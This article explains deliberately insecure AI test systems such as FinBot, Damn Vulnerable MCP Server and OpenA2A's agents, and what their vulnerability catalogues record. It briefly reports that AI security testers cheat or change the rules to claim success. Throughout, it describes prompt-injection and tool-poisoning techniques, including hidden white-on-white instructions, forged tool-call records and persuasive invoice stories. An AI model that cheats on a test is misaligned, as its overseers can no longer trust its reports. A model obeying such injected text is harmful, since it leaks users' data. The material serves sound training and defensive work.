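# Catalogues of intentional vulnerabilities in test AI systems, compared with bug bounties

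## What a deliberately insecure AI system is

A deliberately insecure AI system is a test system whose makers have put security flaws into it on purpose. They usually also publish a list of those flaws, in enough detail for outsiders to reproduce and check each one. People use these systems to practise attack and defence, and anyone who builds or buys a security scanner can test it on a system whose flaws are already known.

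FinBot is a recent example from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot CTF Is Live* (2026) describes it as a capture-the-flag platform, where players break into a prepared system for points. FinBot simulates a company whose AI programs register new vendors, check them for fraud, process their invoices and send them mail. A vendor can upload compliance papers to the company's document store, and nothing stops the vendor from adding instructions in white type on a white page, which a human reviewer won't see but a language model reads like any other text. If an administrator later asks FinBot's assistant to review the papers, it may follow the hidden instructions and use its mail tool to send bank details and tax numbers outside the company.

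*OWASP FinBot Lab*, a workshop guide (Oakley and Modalavalasa, 2026), includes a table of FinBot's agents and tool servers that lists the deliberate weak points of each. For example, the agent that reads compliance papers is vulnerable to poisoned documents, and the mail server is vulnerable to leaks through the message body. One of the 19 challenges, Zero-Click Harvest, is to steal data using only planted text, without tampering with any tool. The data are synthetic, so a successful theft harms nobody.

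### The parts of an agent, and what can go wrong in each

An agent is a language model inside software that acts on what the model writes, by calling a tool or handing work to another agent, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text. The security firm WithSecure describes how an agent works in *Prompt injections could confuse AI-powered agents*. The model writes out a thought about the request. The software looks in that output for an action that needs a tool, runs the tool, and adds the result to the model's input as an "observation". The model then uses the observation to write again, and the cycle repeats until it has dealt with the request.

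Much of the trouble starts with that pasting. Oakley and Modalavalasa point out in their workshop slides that the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the tool descriptions, documents and database records all reach the model in one stream of text. The model cannot reliably tell which words carry authority.

GitHub's *Hack the AI agent* introduces a training game in which an insecure assistant, ProdBot, gains capabilities in stages, each giving the player a new way to attack it. ProdBot starts by turning plain English into shell commands. At the second level it can browse a simulated web, and at the third it uses tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data sources. It then gains memory and ready-made skills, and after that a team of six agents.

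The model at the centre can be at fault by itself. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes a model give the refused content anyway. The weakness then lies in what the model learned, and a correction to the surrounding code can at best screen it off. OWASP's *Basileak* is a test system of this kind: a small open model, Falcon 7B, which its makers trained further so that players could talk it round over six stages. (Researchers also train models with hidden faults, for rather different ends.)

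The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions to the model. FinBot's invoice agent has its approval rules there, and the software inserts the vendor's description of the invoice into the text the model reads alongside them. A well-worded description can therefore get the agent to reveal the confidential rules in its summary. It can also persuade the agent to break the rules, because they are only prose. Oakley and Modalavalasa have players submit an invoice of more than $10,000 from a low-trust vendor, first with a plain description and then with a story about deadlines and executive approval. The plain description will probably fail, but the story can get the same amount approved. They conclude that the tool should handle authorisation, because code can enforce it there.

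Retrieved documents can contain text written by strangers, which exposes a language model to prompt injection, where the model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from its user or operator. In the direct form, the attacker types the text in. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it in a document or web page for someone else's agent to read. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for such attacks, traces the indirect form to work published in 2023. FinBot's white-on-white instructions are an indirect injection.

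Prompt injection is often confused with jailbreaking, partly because the same wording tricks can work for both. Capitella, in *Should You Let ChatGPT Control Your Browser*, distinguishes them by attacker and target: in a jailbreak the user attacks the model's restrictions, while in an indirect injection a third party attacks the user, who may only have asked for a summary. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, complained that after two and a half years nobody had a convincing defence. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition with 41 scenarios, designed with the UK AI Security Institute and several large AI companies. Each scenario gave the attacker a harmless user task, a place to put text and a harmful action to bring about.

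An agent with memory can carry information from one session to the next, including false information. At a New York hackathon in April 2025, one team built a summarising agent that kept past conversations in a shared store. According to the *Recap from OWASP Gen AI Security Project’s – NYC Insecure Agents Hackathon* (2025), anyone who guessed another user's ID could supply misleading text, which the agent would summarise and append to that person's record.

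Some flaws in tools would be familiar to any web developer. FinBot's web pages show each vendor only its own files. But the chat assistant calls the file server directly, and the server doesn't check who owns a file, so a vendor can ask the assistant to delete a competitor's file. Tool poisoning is more particular to agents. Every MCP tool comes with a written description, which the model reads in order to use the tool and which the user normally never sees. An attacker who controls the description can hide instructions in it. Willison credits the security company Invariant Labs with describing the attack, and explains two related attacks. In a rug pull, a tool changes its description after the user has approved it. In tool shadowing, a malicious server connected to the same agent as a trusted one overrides or intercepts calls meant for the trusted server. He thinks software makers can prevent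 rug pulls by alerting users to every change in a tool's description. He had no remedy to suggest for the wider problem of giving an agent both tools that can act and text from strangers.

Linked agents spread whatever one of them has taken in. In FinBot, an orchestrator agent routes each task to a specialist agent and passes the context along. A poisoned vendor profile can reach the administrators' side of the system this way, and can reach other vendors through shared context.

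### Planted flaws, native flaws and the lists that record them

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, code or operation that an attacker can use to break its security. An exploit is the input or procedure that uses that weakness. In FinBot, the vulnerability is the open path from an uploaded document to the model. The white-on-white text is one exploit, and many other wordings might also work.

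A planted flaw is one that the makers put in on purpose, while a native flaw is one that nobody intended. In *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, the cryptographer Schneier (2025) discusses a native flaw very similar to FinBot's planted one. Notion, a popular note-taking product, had just released agents, and hidden instructions could make them steal data. He explains the flaw with Willison's "lethal trifecta": the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three capabilities is vulnerable to this kind of theft, but they are also much of why people want agents.

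Somebody has to find native flaws. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how researchers tested their own bank's new chatbot and found that it would pass on script code they had placed in an uploaded PDF or the reference line of a bank transfer. A customer who then asked the chatbot to list the month's transactions could lose control of the banking session. The researchers told the bank, which soon deployed a fix.

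A bug bounty programme pays outsiders for valid reports of flaws in a live product. A disclosure policy is a company's published rules for receiving such reports, with or without payment.

A planted flaw and a native one may work in exactly the same way, and an outsider can't always tell them apart, even with the code. A review of FinBot by Open Agent AI Security describes an administrative address that accepts text without a login and writes it straight into the agent's system prompt, and rates this flaw as critical. It would be an emergency in a live product, but in FinBot it could be an exercise, and the finding alone isn't enough to tell whether the flaw was planted. That requires the makers' vulnerability catalogue, the documented list of a test system's planted flaws, with what is needed to reproduce and check each one. A test system can also have native flaws, which will be missing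 from the catalogue until somebody notices them.

A catalogue of planted vulnerabilities looks similar to the better-known CVE register (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), which gives public reference numbers to single vulnerabilities in released products. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* (2026) describes an insecure customer-support system that the security firm built, with 19 tools on four levels of privilege, and explains its design through real cases. One is CVE-2025-49596, a flaw in MCP Inspector, a debugging program with more than 78,000 downloads a week. The program accepted commands from any web page without requiring a login, so a hostile page could take control of a developer's machine as soon as the developer visited it. Otto Support has internal services that trust local access in much the same way. People can look up the CVE number to find out which product to patch. The planted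 version gives them nothing to patch, but they can learn from it what to look for.

The OWASP Top 10 lists are more general still, because they rank kinds of risk rather than flaws in particular systems. The 2026 edition for agents, which had more than 100 contributing experts and practitioners, has ten entries, from "Agent Goal Hijack" to "Rogue Agents". FinBot's poisoned mail tool is an instance of the fourth, supply chain vulnerabilities. A maker can label a planted flaw with a Top 10 category, but only the specific flaw can be reproduced. OWASP also keeps a directory of vulnerable applications, which lists the test systems but leaves it to their makers to list the individual flaws.

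### From WebGoat to insecure agents

The practice of building deliberately insecure systems began with websites. OWASP built WebGoat, a deliberately insecure Java application, because few learners have an online bank or bookshop of their own to attack, and attacking someone else's is neither safe nor legal. OWASP also says security professionals need a platform they know is vulnerable so they can check whether their scanners perform as advertised. In one WebGoat lesson, described in OWASP's *Section 2*, the learner steals fake credit card numbers using SQL injection, which means entering database commands into an input field, and can consult hints and code.

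Damn Vulnerable Web Application followed the same idea, and later makers keep borrowing its joking name for their own titles. Juice Shop, a later project, is a fake online store whose flaws cover the entire OWASP Top Ten for web applications. OWASP offers it for training and contests and as a "guinea pig" for security tools. FinBot's creators, Helen Oakley and Allie Howe, had Juice Shop in mind. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *FinBot Agentic AI Capture The Flag (CTF) Application* calls FinBot the "Juice Shop for Agentic AI".

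An early AI version of such software was WithSecure Labs' *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent* (2023), adapted from a contest challenge at BSides London, a security conference. It simulates a chatbot that looks up a customer's transactions, and WithSecure meant it for security researchers, developers and enthusiasts. The player's first goal is to see another customer's transactions. The neatest method is to attack the agent's thought-and-observation cycle by typing a message formatted like its own record of a tool call and result. The model then continues as if it had looked up the current user and found somebody else. The second goal is to get a password, which the player does by using the same new flaw to send database commands, the SQL injection taught in WebGoat. The chatbot needed GPT-4 because the cheaper models of 2023 could not use tools reliably.

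Ganesan's *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server* moved the exercise from the chatbot to the tools. Harish Santhanalakshmi Ganesan wrote it for security researchers, developers and AI safety professionals, and it simulates badly made MCP servers in ten challenges:

| Level | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Easy | Basic prompt injection; tool poisoning; excessive permissions |
| Medium | Rug pull; tool shadowing; indirect prompt injection; theft of login tokens |
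| Hard | Malicious code execution; remote access through command injection; an attack that chains several flaws |

Token theft and command injection have long been familiar in ordinary software, but tool poisoning, rug pulls and shadowing depend on a model that reads tool descriptions and acts on them. Ganesan's *Challenges Guide* lists the vulnerability behind each challenge, and a separate set of guides gives the solutions, so the project has its own small catalogue. Ganesan credits two AI products, Cursor and Manus, with helping to build the project, so it may also contain unplanned flaws besides the ten planned ones.

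Later projects are larger. OpenA2A's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent*, for example, is a fleet of insecure agents. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Insecure Agent Samples* is a repository of insecure code and bad configurations rather than a simulated company. It is for developers who build agents with common frameworks (ready-made code libraries) such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Amazon Bedrock Agents. The page carries a warning that the samples are insecure on purpose.

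Not all of the material behind the collection was made insecure on purpose. The New York hackathon was a step towards gathering such samples, and its organisers invited people to build insecure agents "knowingly or unknowingly". Participants ranged from students to senior technical architects, and they had two hours. The organisers mainly learned how easy it is to write an insecure agent, which suggests that a fair number of the flaws were introduced by accident and collected afterwards.

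The choice of framework seems to explain little about why an AI system is vulnerable. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, built the same application in both CrewAI and AutoGen and ran the same attacks on each version. Most of the attacks worked regardless of framework. They succeeded because of insecure design, misconfiguration and unsafe connections to tools, which a developer can reproduce in any of the frameworks that OWASP's samples cover.

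## What one catalogue entry records

A catalogue entry has to let a stranger trigger one flaw and recognise when the attack has worked. Juice Shop, the fake online store, keeps all its entries in one file, and OWASP Juice Shop's *Integration* describes the format. The store now has a chatbot with planted flaws, so the file covers prompt injection as well as ordinary web attacks. *AgentXploit* (Liang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a much fuller entry from its benchmark of 72 flaws in 12 open-source AI agent projects. Those flaws are unintentional and come from public reports, but a tester needs the same information to reproduce them.

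### The fields, and what goes wrong without them

An entry needs an identifier that stays the same when somebody rewords the title. Juice Shop gives each challenge a short key, which it can send to a scoring server when a player solves the challenge. Without the key, the server would have to match titles, and two testers comparing notes couldn't be sure they meant the same flaw.

The entry also has to name the affected component and its version, because test systems change quickly. Damn Vulnerable AI Agent, the fleet of insecure agents from OpenA2A, had 14 agents in release 0.8.2 and has 19 in release 0.9.2. Release 0.8.0 had already moved every agent to a new network port. A script that still used the old ports would get no response, and a careless scorer could take that to mean that no vulnerability was found. Even the goal of an exercise can differ between copies. OWASP Juice Shop's *Challenge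 hunting*, the guide to release 20.0.0, sets a limit of 10 seconds for submitting ten pieces of feedback, while the Juice Shop demonstration site allowed 20 seconds in May 2026.

The type of weakness indicates what kind of repair is needed. Liang and colleagues print an example entry for GPT Academic, a program that helps researchers with their papers. It merges documents written in the typesetting language LaTeX, where one document can include another by naming it. The program doesn't check those names, so an attacker can name any file on the server and read it. The entry's label for this is path traversal, which means escaping from the folder a program should stay in. If the entry recorded only that an AI assistant leaks files, a developer might spend a week rewriting the system prompt, which wouldn't help because the fault is in the code that opens the files.

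Preconditions are the things an attack needs in place before it can work, such as a login, a setting or an outside service. One Juice Shop challenge depends on a key to an outside service, and the demonstration site marked that key as missing, so a player who failed there may have done nothing wrong. A tester can also succeed from a position that no attacker would have. For example, an AI tester that has read the administrator's password in a configuration file hasn't shown that a customer could do any harm. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, warns that AI testers quietly change the rules. It advises enforcing the attacker's position and preconditions, not just writing them into the prompt, and reproducing every successful exploit from the expected starting position.

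The steps to reproduce a flaw often describe only one of several ways to reach it. OWASP Juice Shop's *Challenge solutions* gives a single solution for most challenges, typically the one its author found easiest or most obvious. A player who uses a different method has still found the flaw. But if an entry has no steps, nobody can easily check that the flaw exists. Liang and colleagues ran a known exploit against each target before adding it to the benchmark.

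People easily confuse severity, the damage a flaw would do in a live product, with difficulty, how hard it is to find or exploit. OWASP Juice Shop's stars and OpenA2A's points both measure difficulty. Juice Shop gives two stars out of six for talking the chatbot into issuing a coupon, and three for copying the structure of the whole database. OpenA2A awards 100 points for an API key leak and 500 for compromising SecureBot, its best-defended agent, though an easy key leak would be an emergency in many companies. A scorer has to count a trivial leak and a complete takeover as equals if entries don't record severity, and a beginner may start with SecureBot if they don't record difficulty.

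The last field records the fix. Many Juice Shop entries link to OWASP's advice on the weakness. GitHub asks players of its training game to repair the code and keep it functional, so they can't just delete the feature. A fix can be too narrow. In one case from Liang and colleagues, the agent program AutoGPT checked only the first word of a command and then passed the whole line to the operating system's shell. A developer who blocked the character that joins two commands would stop one attack, but an attacker could still start a permitted program and have it do something forbidden. The entry should name the cause of both attacks, which is that AutoGPT checks only part of what the shell runs. Makers who have a good fix can also build a hardened twin, a copy of the component without the flaw, and use it to catch tools that raise false alarms.

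### Proof of success and the expected finding

A tester's own claim of success is weak evidence, particularly when the tester is a language model. In the GPT Academic entry, a file on the target machine contains a secret random string, which the tester must retrieve by attacking from a separate machine. A program that the tester cannot access then checks that a proof file exists, that the string has the right form, and that it matches the one on the target.

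The check can be wrong. Under the printed instructions, the tester saves the string in one file, but the printed check looks for a proof file with a different name. If the running benchmark had the same mismatch, a tester could carry out the attack correctly and score nothing. Liang and colleagues tested their checks against the known exploits, so the mismatch may exist only in print, but such testing is necessary to catch errors like this.

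*AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2025) describes one way to check an AI agent's claim that it can inject commands into a database. The agent must supply two web requests, one that should make the database pause for one second and one that should make it pause for five. A checker then sends both requests itself and measures the difference in response time.

Making a check stricter keeps out more false discoveries but also rejects more real ones. Suppose an agent claims that it can read any file on a server. The check could require a request that returns the server's password file, which an agent might find a way to fake. Or it could require a program that fetches whichever file the checker names. That is harder to fake, but an agent that has found a real flaw may still fail to write the program. Dolan-Gavitt also warns that language models look for ways to cheat,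 since cheating is easier than finding a new vulnerability.

Some tools read code and report what looks wrong without attacking anything, so an entry also needs an expected finding, meaning what a competent tool should report. Praxen's *HelperBot Analysis Report* (2026) gives eight findings on HelperBot, one of OpenA2A's agents. Praxen is a tool that compares an agent's code with written rules for its behaviour, and each finding has a severity rating, the lines of code that support it and a recommended repair. OpenA2A lists three weaknesses for HelperBot: prompt injection, data leaks and context manipulation (getting the agent to accept a false history of the conversation). Several findings clearly match these, but the finding that HelperBot accepts requests from any website a user has open matches none of them. It could be a native flaw, or a planted one that OpenA2A left out of its summary.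 Without an expected finding, a scorer can't tell whether to count it as a hit, a false alarm or neither.

Liang and colleagues credit a tool only if it identifies both the dangerous operation in the entry and a suitable way for an attacker to reach it. Their own tool found eight other vulnerabilities in the same projects, which they listed separately and did not count in its score.

### What the learner sees and what the scorer sees

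A learner who read the whole entry would have nothing left to find, so Juice Shop players start with only a title, a category, a difficulty rating and a one-line goal, such as getting the chatbot to grant a coupon of 50% or more. They can unlock hints one at a time. OWASP recommends at least two or three hints per challenge and discourages more than six. The solutions are in a separate appendix, which OWASP describes as a last resort.

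When a player solves a challenge, the store can send the scorer the challenge's key, the number of hints the player unlocked, and an estimated probability, between 0 and 1, that the player cheated. A teacher can therefore distinguish someone who worked out the attack from someone who read five hints first.

Juice Shop's separation depends on the player's restraint, because anyone can open the appendix. That works for a person who wants to learn, but an AI tester whose goal is a high score has no reason to avoid it, so Liang and colleagues remove the fields. In their full task, the tester gets the code, a running copy of the program, a way to send it input and a time limit. They withhold the CVE number, the vulnerable function, the exploit, any discussion of the repair and the details of the success check. In a second version of the task, they provide the description of the flaw and the goal.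 Their attacking agent succeeded on 88.0% of the flaws with that description, while their whole system succeeded on 59.3% without it. A score is therefore hard to interpret without a list of the fields the tester could see.

### How Damn Vulnerable AI Agent arranges its entries

OpenA2A records the fields of an entry in several places. A table of the 19 agents lists each one's name, network port, security level and weaknesses. Thirteen are chat agents, four are MCP tool servers, and two pass messages between agents. LegacyBot has every vulnerability switched on. An attacker can send LongwindBot so much text that its safety instructions drop out of the model's input. SecureBot is the hardened reference, and three other agents each have a second copy that runs the same code with a protection added.

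A list of 22 challenges gives learners their goals and points. After an attack, the dashboard shows the text the attacker sent, the agent's reply with any leaked secrets highlighted, and an explanation of the weakness and the defence. It also offers a command that sends the same text to SecureBot, so the learner can watch the attack fail.

The answer key is in another part of the project, a set of 85 scenario folders. Each folder contains a small vulnerable set-up and a file of expected checks. One is called "aitool-jupyter-noauth", which suggests a Jupyter notebook (a tool for running code in a browser) that requires no login. One command scans a folder and compares the results with its file of expected checks. An option makes the command also repair the set-up and scan it again.

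The expected checks in the file are those from HackMyAgent, OpenA2A's own scanner, that OpenA2A has confirmed fire on that folder. This works well for testing whether a new version of HackMyAgent still finds what the old one found, but much less well for scoring other scanners. If HackMyAgent has no check for a real weakness in a folder, the weakness won't be in the file, and another scanner that reports it gets no credit. HackMyAgent itself should get full marks almost automatically, because the list comes from its own results. Anyone who wants to score several tools on these folders therefore needs an independent list of the flaws.

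### From a poisoned document to a listener

OpenA2A documents a complete test for one pair of agents, RAGBot and RAGBot-AIM. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. RAGBot-AIM runs the same code as RAGBot, plus a protection called AIM that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions. RAGBot-AIM's list allows it to read documents and reply in the chat.

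The test program first opens a listener, a tiny web server on the same machine that waits for one message. It then gives RAGBot a document containing an instruction to send data to the listener's address. RAGBot follows the instruction by calling a tool that makes an outgoing web request, and the data arrives at the listener. The program then repeats the procedure with RAGBot-AIM, which makes the same tool call, but AIM blocks it because outgoing web requests aren't on the list. AIM also logs the blocked call and lowers the agent's "trust score" from 30 to 24 out of 100.

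| Step | RAGBot | RAGBot-AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Injected document reached the agent | Yes | Yes |
| Agent attempted to send data | Yes | Yes |
| Action ran | Yes | No |
| Listener received data | Yes | No |

The last row alone wouldn't show why RAGBot-AIM passed. The document might never have arrived, or the agent might have ignored it. The second row rules out both explanations. OpenA2A also provides a switch that turns AIM off in RAGBot-AIM. The agent then behaves exactly like RAGBot and the test fails, which is good evidence that AIM makes the difference.

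This test works only if the agent can reach the listener, a condition that is easy to miss. Many people run the agents in Docker, which packages software in a sealed container. Inside a container, the address for "this machine" means the container itself, so RAGBot's data never reaches the listener outside, and the test wrongly records that no data left the agent. The mistake is noticeable here because the test can pass only if the unprotected agent leaks. Someone who ran only RAGBot-AIM in Docker would also see no data arrive and could easily credit AIM.

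OpenA2A makes and promotes AIM. Its page for the test system matches each type of attack to an OpenA2A product, and users can send the blocked attempt to a hosted AIM account. *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (Fane, 2026) proposes the project's way of identifying AI agents as an open standard, with a behavioural trust score as a central element. So the demonstration is partly an advertisement, and OpenA2A chose an attack that passes through the point where AIM acts.

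OpenA2A is careful to claim only that AIM denied this one outgoing action, and it warns that RAGBot-AIM can still leak data in its chat replies. The test doesn't compare AIM with simpler defences. For example, an agent that only needs to read documents and answer questions could do without a tool for outgoing requests, and then AIM would have nothing to block in this attack.

### Flaws that work only some of the time

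A missing ownership check in a file server lets the attacker through every time, but a flaw that depends on a language model's response to the attacker's text may not. The model's output usually involves some random choice, so the same text can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. PortSwigger's *Lab* is a training exercise in which the player manipulates an AI-powered website scanner into deleting another user's account. It comes with a warning that the live model "can be unpredictable" and that players may have to reword their text or repeat the scan. After one failure, a player can't tell whether the attack was wrong or would work on another try.

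The choice of model also matters. In Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent, the banking chatbot, the attack might fail only because the model is too weak to use the tools.

One remedy is to replace the model with a simulation whose behaviour is fixed. OpenA2A does this by default, and the RAGBot test needs no outside model. According to Praxen's reading of the code, HelperBot in this mode returns part of its own description when a user asks about the system prompt. Praxen also found that when a user mentions an earlier agreement, HelperBot replies that it remembers the conversation, although there was no earlier conversation. Open Agent AI Security's *HelperBot Analysis*, also based on the code, points to a built-in response that rewards attempts to override the agent's instructions.

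Simulation is free to run and gives the same result every time, which suits beginners and automatic tests. It's also adequate for checking the software around the model, such as AIM, which should refuse a forbidden tool call whether a real model or a script made it. But a simulation is a poor test of persuasion. A subtle argument that would work on a real model may fail because it lacks the expected words, while a clumsy message with those words may succeed. A tool could do well on HelperBot by learning its trigger words.

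The other remedy is to use a live model and record how often the attack succeeds. OpenA2A offers this mode to anyone with an OpenAI or Anthropic key. HelperBot passes the user's message to a real model, along with a system prompt that contains a secret key and encourages the model to share its instructions. The model will probably share them, but it may not. This setup is closer to a real product, but it costs money and its results vary. Liang and colleagues ran each of their main tests three times with the same settings. On the 13 flaws where the attack arrives through outside data, their system succeeded 59.0% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 8.9 percentage points. They advise anyone repeating the work to expect similar rates rather than identical runs.

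The same flaw therefore needs a different entry for each kind of model:

| Field | Simulated model | Live model |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | RAGBot obeys a retrieved document and sends data out | The same |
| Version | RAGBot 0.9.2, fixed replies | RAGBot 0.9.2, model version v |
| One attempt | One run | One new session with the same document |
| Proof | Listener receives the data | The same |
| Result | Vulnerable: yes | k successes in n attempts on model version v, e.g. 6 in 20 |

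The 6 in 20 figure is invented, but it shows what an entry would leave out if it recorded only "vulnerable: yes". If an attack works with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a true rate of 30%, a tester who tries once has a 70% chance of seeing no success, and a tester who tries five times has a 17% chance. The first tester is therefore far more likely to report that the flaw doesn't exist, even if the two are equally skilled.

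Twenty attempts also give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If 6 of 20 succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52% (the 95% Wilson interval). With 60 successes in 200 attempts, the range narrows to between 24% and 37%. So 20 attempts could leave it unclear whether the flaw meets a threshold such as the 50% reproducibility that OpenAI's bug bounty requires. The rate also applies only to the version of the model tested, and a later version may have a very different one.

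The entry must define what counts as an attempt, because an attacker who may revise the injected text after each failure will do much better. Liang and colleagues tested their attacking agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that supplies the places to inject text. The agent succeeded on 48.0% of tasks before any revision and 79.2% after up to 50 rounds of revision. Either figure could be reported as the success rate, so a reader who doesn't know which one an entry records could badly misjudge the risk.

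Some published percentages can be mistaken for success rates. OpenA2A's "pwn rate" is the share of seven different attack texts that an agent fell for. HelperBot fell for one of the seven (14%) and LegacyBot for six (86%). The 14% doesn't show whether HelperBot falls for that one text every time or only occasionally.

With a live model, the RAGBot test would need a count for each of its four steps. Suppose RAGBot-AIM receives the poisoned document 20 times and the listener never gets any data. If the model attempted the forbidden call six times, AIM blocked six leaks. If the model never attempted it, the 20 runs are no evidence that AIM works, because AIM had nothing to block.

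## How entries are grouped, counted and matched to standard lists

A catalogue may hold dozens of entries, and people look for different things in it. A developer wants the flaws in one piece of code, while a learner wants an easy one to start with.

Kyze-Labs' *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server (DVMCP)* is large enough to need several ways of grouping its entries. It simulates a company, NovaTech Solutions, with 28 tools in six departments and 38 challenges on four levels of difficulty. Ganesan's project of the same name is separate and has ten challenges.

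### Ways to arrange a catalogue

Kyze-Labs groups its tools by component, with each department as a component. Someone who looks after a real finance system can run only the finance department, which has tools for payments, invoices and wire transfers. The OWASP GenAI Security Project similarly sorts its insecure samples by framework, which suits a developer who uses just one. But this kind of grouping makes it easy to miss connections between components. For example, all six NovaTech departments share one database, so a flaw in the human resources staff search can expose the finance records.

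Grouping flaws by type of weakness brings together those that need the same sort of repair. Kyze-Labs labels three challenges as SQL injection, and a developer who knows how to separate user input from database commands can fix all three. But its 19 categories aren't all weaknesses. SQL injection is a fault in code, a rug pull is a method of attack, and data exfiltration (getting data out) is an attacker's goal. Some challenges therefore belong in two categories. For example, Kyze-Labs labels Deploy Key Heist as both path traversal and exfiltration.

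A security team that mainly worries about leaks would rather group flaws by the attacker's goal. Kyze-Labs has separate categories for data that leaves as plain text, in encoded form, or through a side channel such as the timing of responses. A team that has blocked plain-text leaks can look through the other two categories for routes it has missed. The flaws in such a group may have nothing else in common, so this grouping is little help in planning repairs.

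Difficulty gives learners an order to work in. The ten beginner challenges each need one tool and an obvious attack and earn 50 points, while the eight expert ones earn 300 to 500. Kyze-Labs also uses the four levels as settings that change how the tools behave:

| Setting | Defences | Hints |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | None; error messages reveal internal details | All |
| Intermediate | Blocks database commands that delete data; hides some fields | On request |
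| Advanced | Safer database queries, with a known gap; limits on use; a list of banned commands | First only |
| Expert | Filters that encoded text can get past; simulated approval delays | None |

Because the defences and the hints change together, a teacher can't tell whether the filters or the lack of hints caused a player's lower score on the expert setting.

An attack chain is a series of steps in which each makes the next possible. Kyze-Labs' challenge The Long Con takes three steps, and Cross-Origin Pivot passes through at least four departments. Chains show why a minor flaw can matter, since a password revealed in a file can let somebody change the company's software. They are less useful for finding out which flaws a player can exploit, because a player who fails at step two never gets to try step three.

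A catalogue can support all of these arrangements if every entry records the component, weakness, goal, difficulty and any chains it belongs to. Readers can then sort the list themselves.

### What the standard lists classify

Each project invents its own categories, which makes catalogues hard to compare, so makers often match their entries to standard lists. Four of these lists are particularly relevant to AI systems, and they classify different things.

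The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks risks in software built on large language models. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) gives the current ranking, published in August 2026, and the changes since the 2025 edition:

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency (more power to act than the task needs) | 6 |
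| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (running up huge computing costs) | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (faults in how software stores and looks up text for a model) | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

A label such as "LLM03" is ambiguous without a year, because it meant supply chain in the 2025 edition and means excessive agency in the current one. OWASP's own insecure agent samples use the 2025 labels, so anyone comparing them with a newer catalogue has to convert the numbers.

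A vote among practitioners counts for three-quarters of the ranking, so the ranks don't show how often each kind of flaw occurs. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but wouldn't have made the top ten on the incidents alone. The list attributes this to a "defense effect", in which developers work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean cases reach the databases. That may be right, but the incident count can't confirm it, because unreported flaws would also keep the count low.

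The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications also has 2026 in its title, although it came out in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list treats the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, has memory and affects other systems. The agentic list's entries include memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, and cascading failures, which Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025) describes as one agent's error spreading through the agents linked to it.

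MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes *ATLAS* (2026), a list of what attackers do. The current version, 2026.07, has 16 tactics, which are goals such as gaining access or stealing data, and many techniques, which are ways of reaching them. Each technique has a maturity label. Jailbreaking is "Realized", making an agent use its tools for the attacker is "Demonstrated", and extracting a system prompt is only "Feasible". These labels apply to the technique in general, so a planted flaw isn't more realistic just because its technique is "Realized".

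MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which classifies the underlying mistakes in design, code or configuration that make attacks possible. According to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026), version 5.0 came out on 28 October 2026 with 956 weaknesses. A release in April had added a selection for AI, *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*. Only four of its 17 weaknesses are specific to AI: mishandling of inputs altered to fool a recognition system, failure to check a generative model's output, unsafe model settings, and prompts that mix outside text with the developer's instructions. The other 13, including path traversal, command injection and missing authorisation, also occur in ordinary software. MITRE notes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such ordinary weaknesses.

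MITRE forbids using the selection itself as a label for a real vulnerability, so the maker of an insecure agent can't write "AI weakness" in an entry and has to name a particular mistake. This can be difficult, because MITRE admits that common AI attacks are still hard to separate from the weaknesses behind them. "Prompt injection", for example, is the name of an attack, and two systems may be open to it for different reasons.

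### One poisoned document in four lists

RAGBot, the agent in OpenA2A's test, reads a document with hidden instructions and sends data to an outside address. This one flaw has a place in all four lists:

| List | What it classifies | Match for RAGBot |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10, 2026 | Risk in an application | LLM01, prompt injection; also LLM02, sensitive information disclosure, and LLM03, excessive agency |
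| OWASP Agentic Top 10 | Risk from a model that acts | ASI01, agent goal hijack |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's technique | Retrieval content crafting (T0066), prompt injection (T0051), exfiltration via tool invocation (T0086) |
| CWE | Root cause | Possibly CWE-1427, unsafe prompt construction; also CWE-862, missing authorisation |

The match to the agentic list is simple because Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* describes goal hijack as changing an agent's goals through its natural-language input, and lists exfiltration as one result.

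In ATLAS, the flaw needs a label for each of the attacker's steps: writing the document, taking over the model and sending the data out. MITRE's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the last step, in which the tool itself may be legitimate. Other versions of the attack would need more labels, such as "RAG Poisoning" if the attacker first had to get the document into a company's database, or "LLM Prompt Obfuscation" if the text were white on a white page, as in FinBot.

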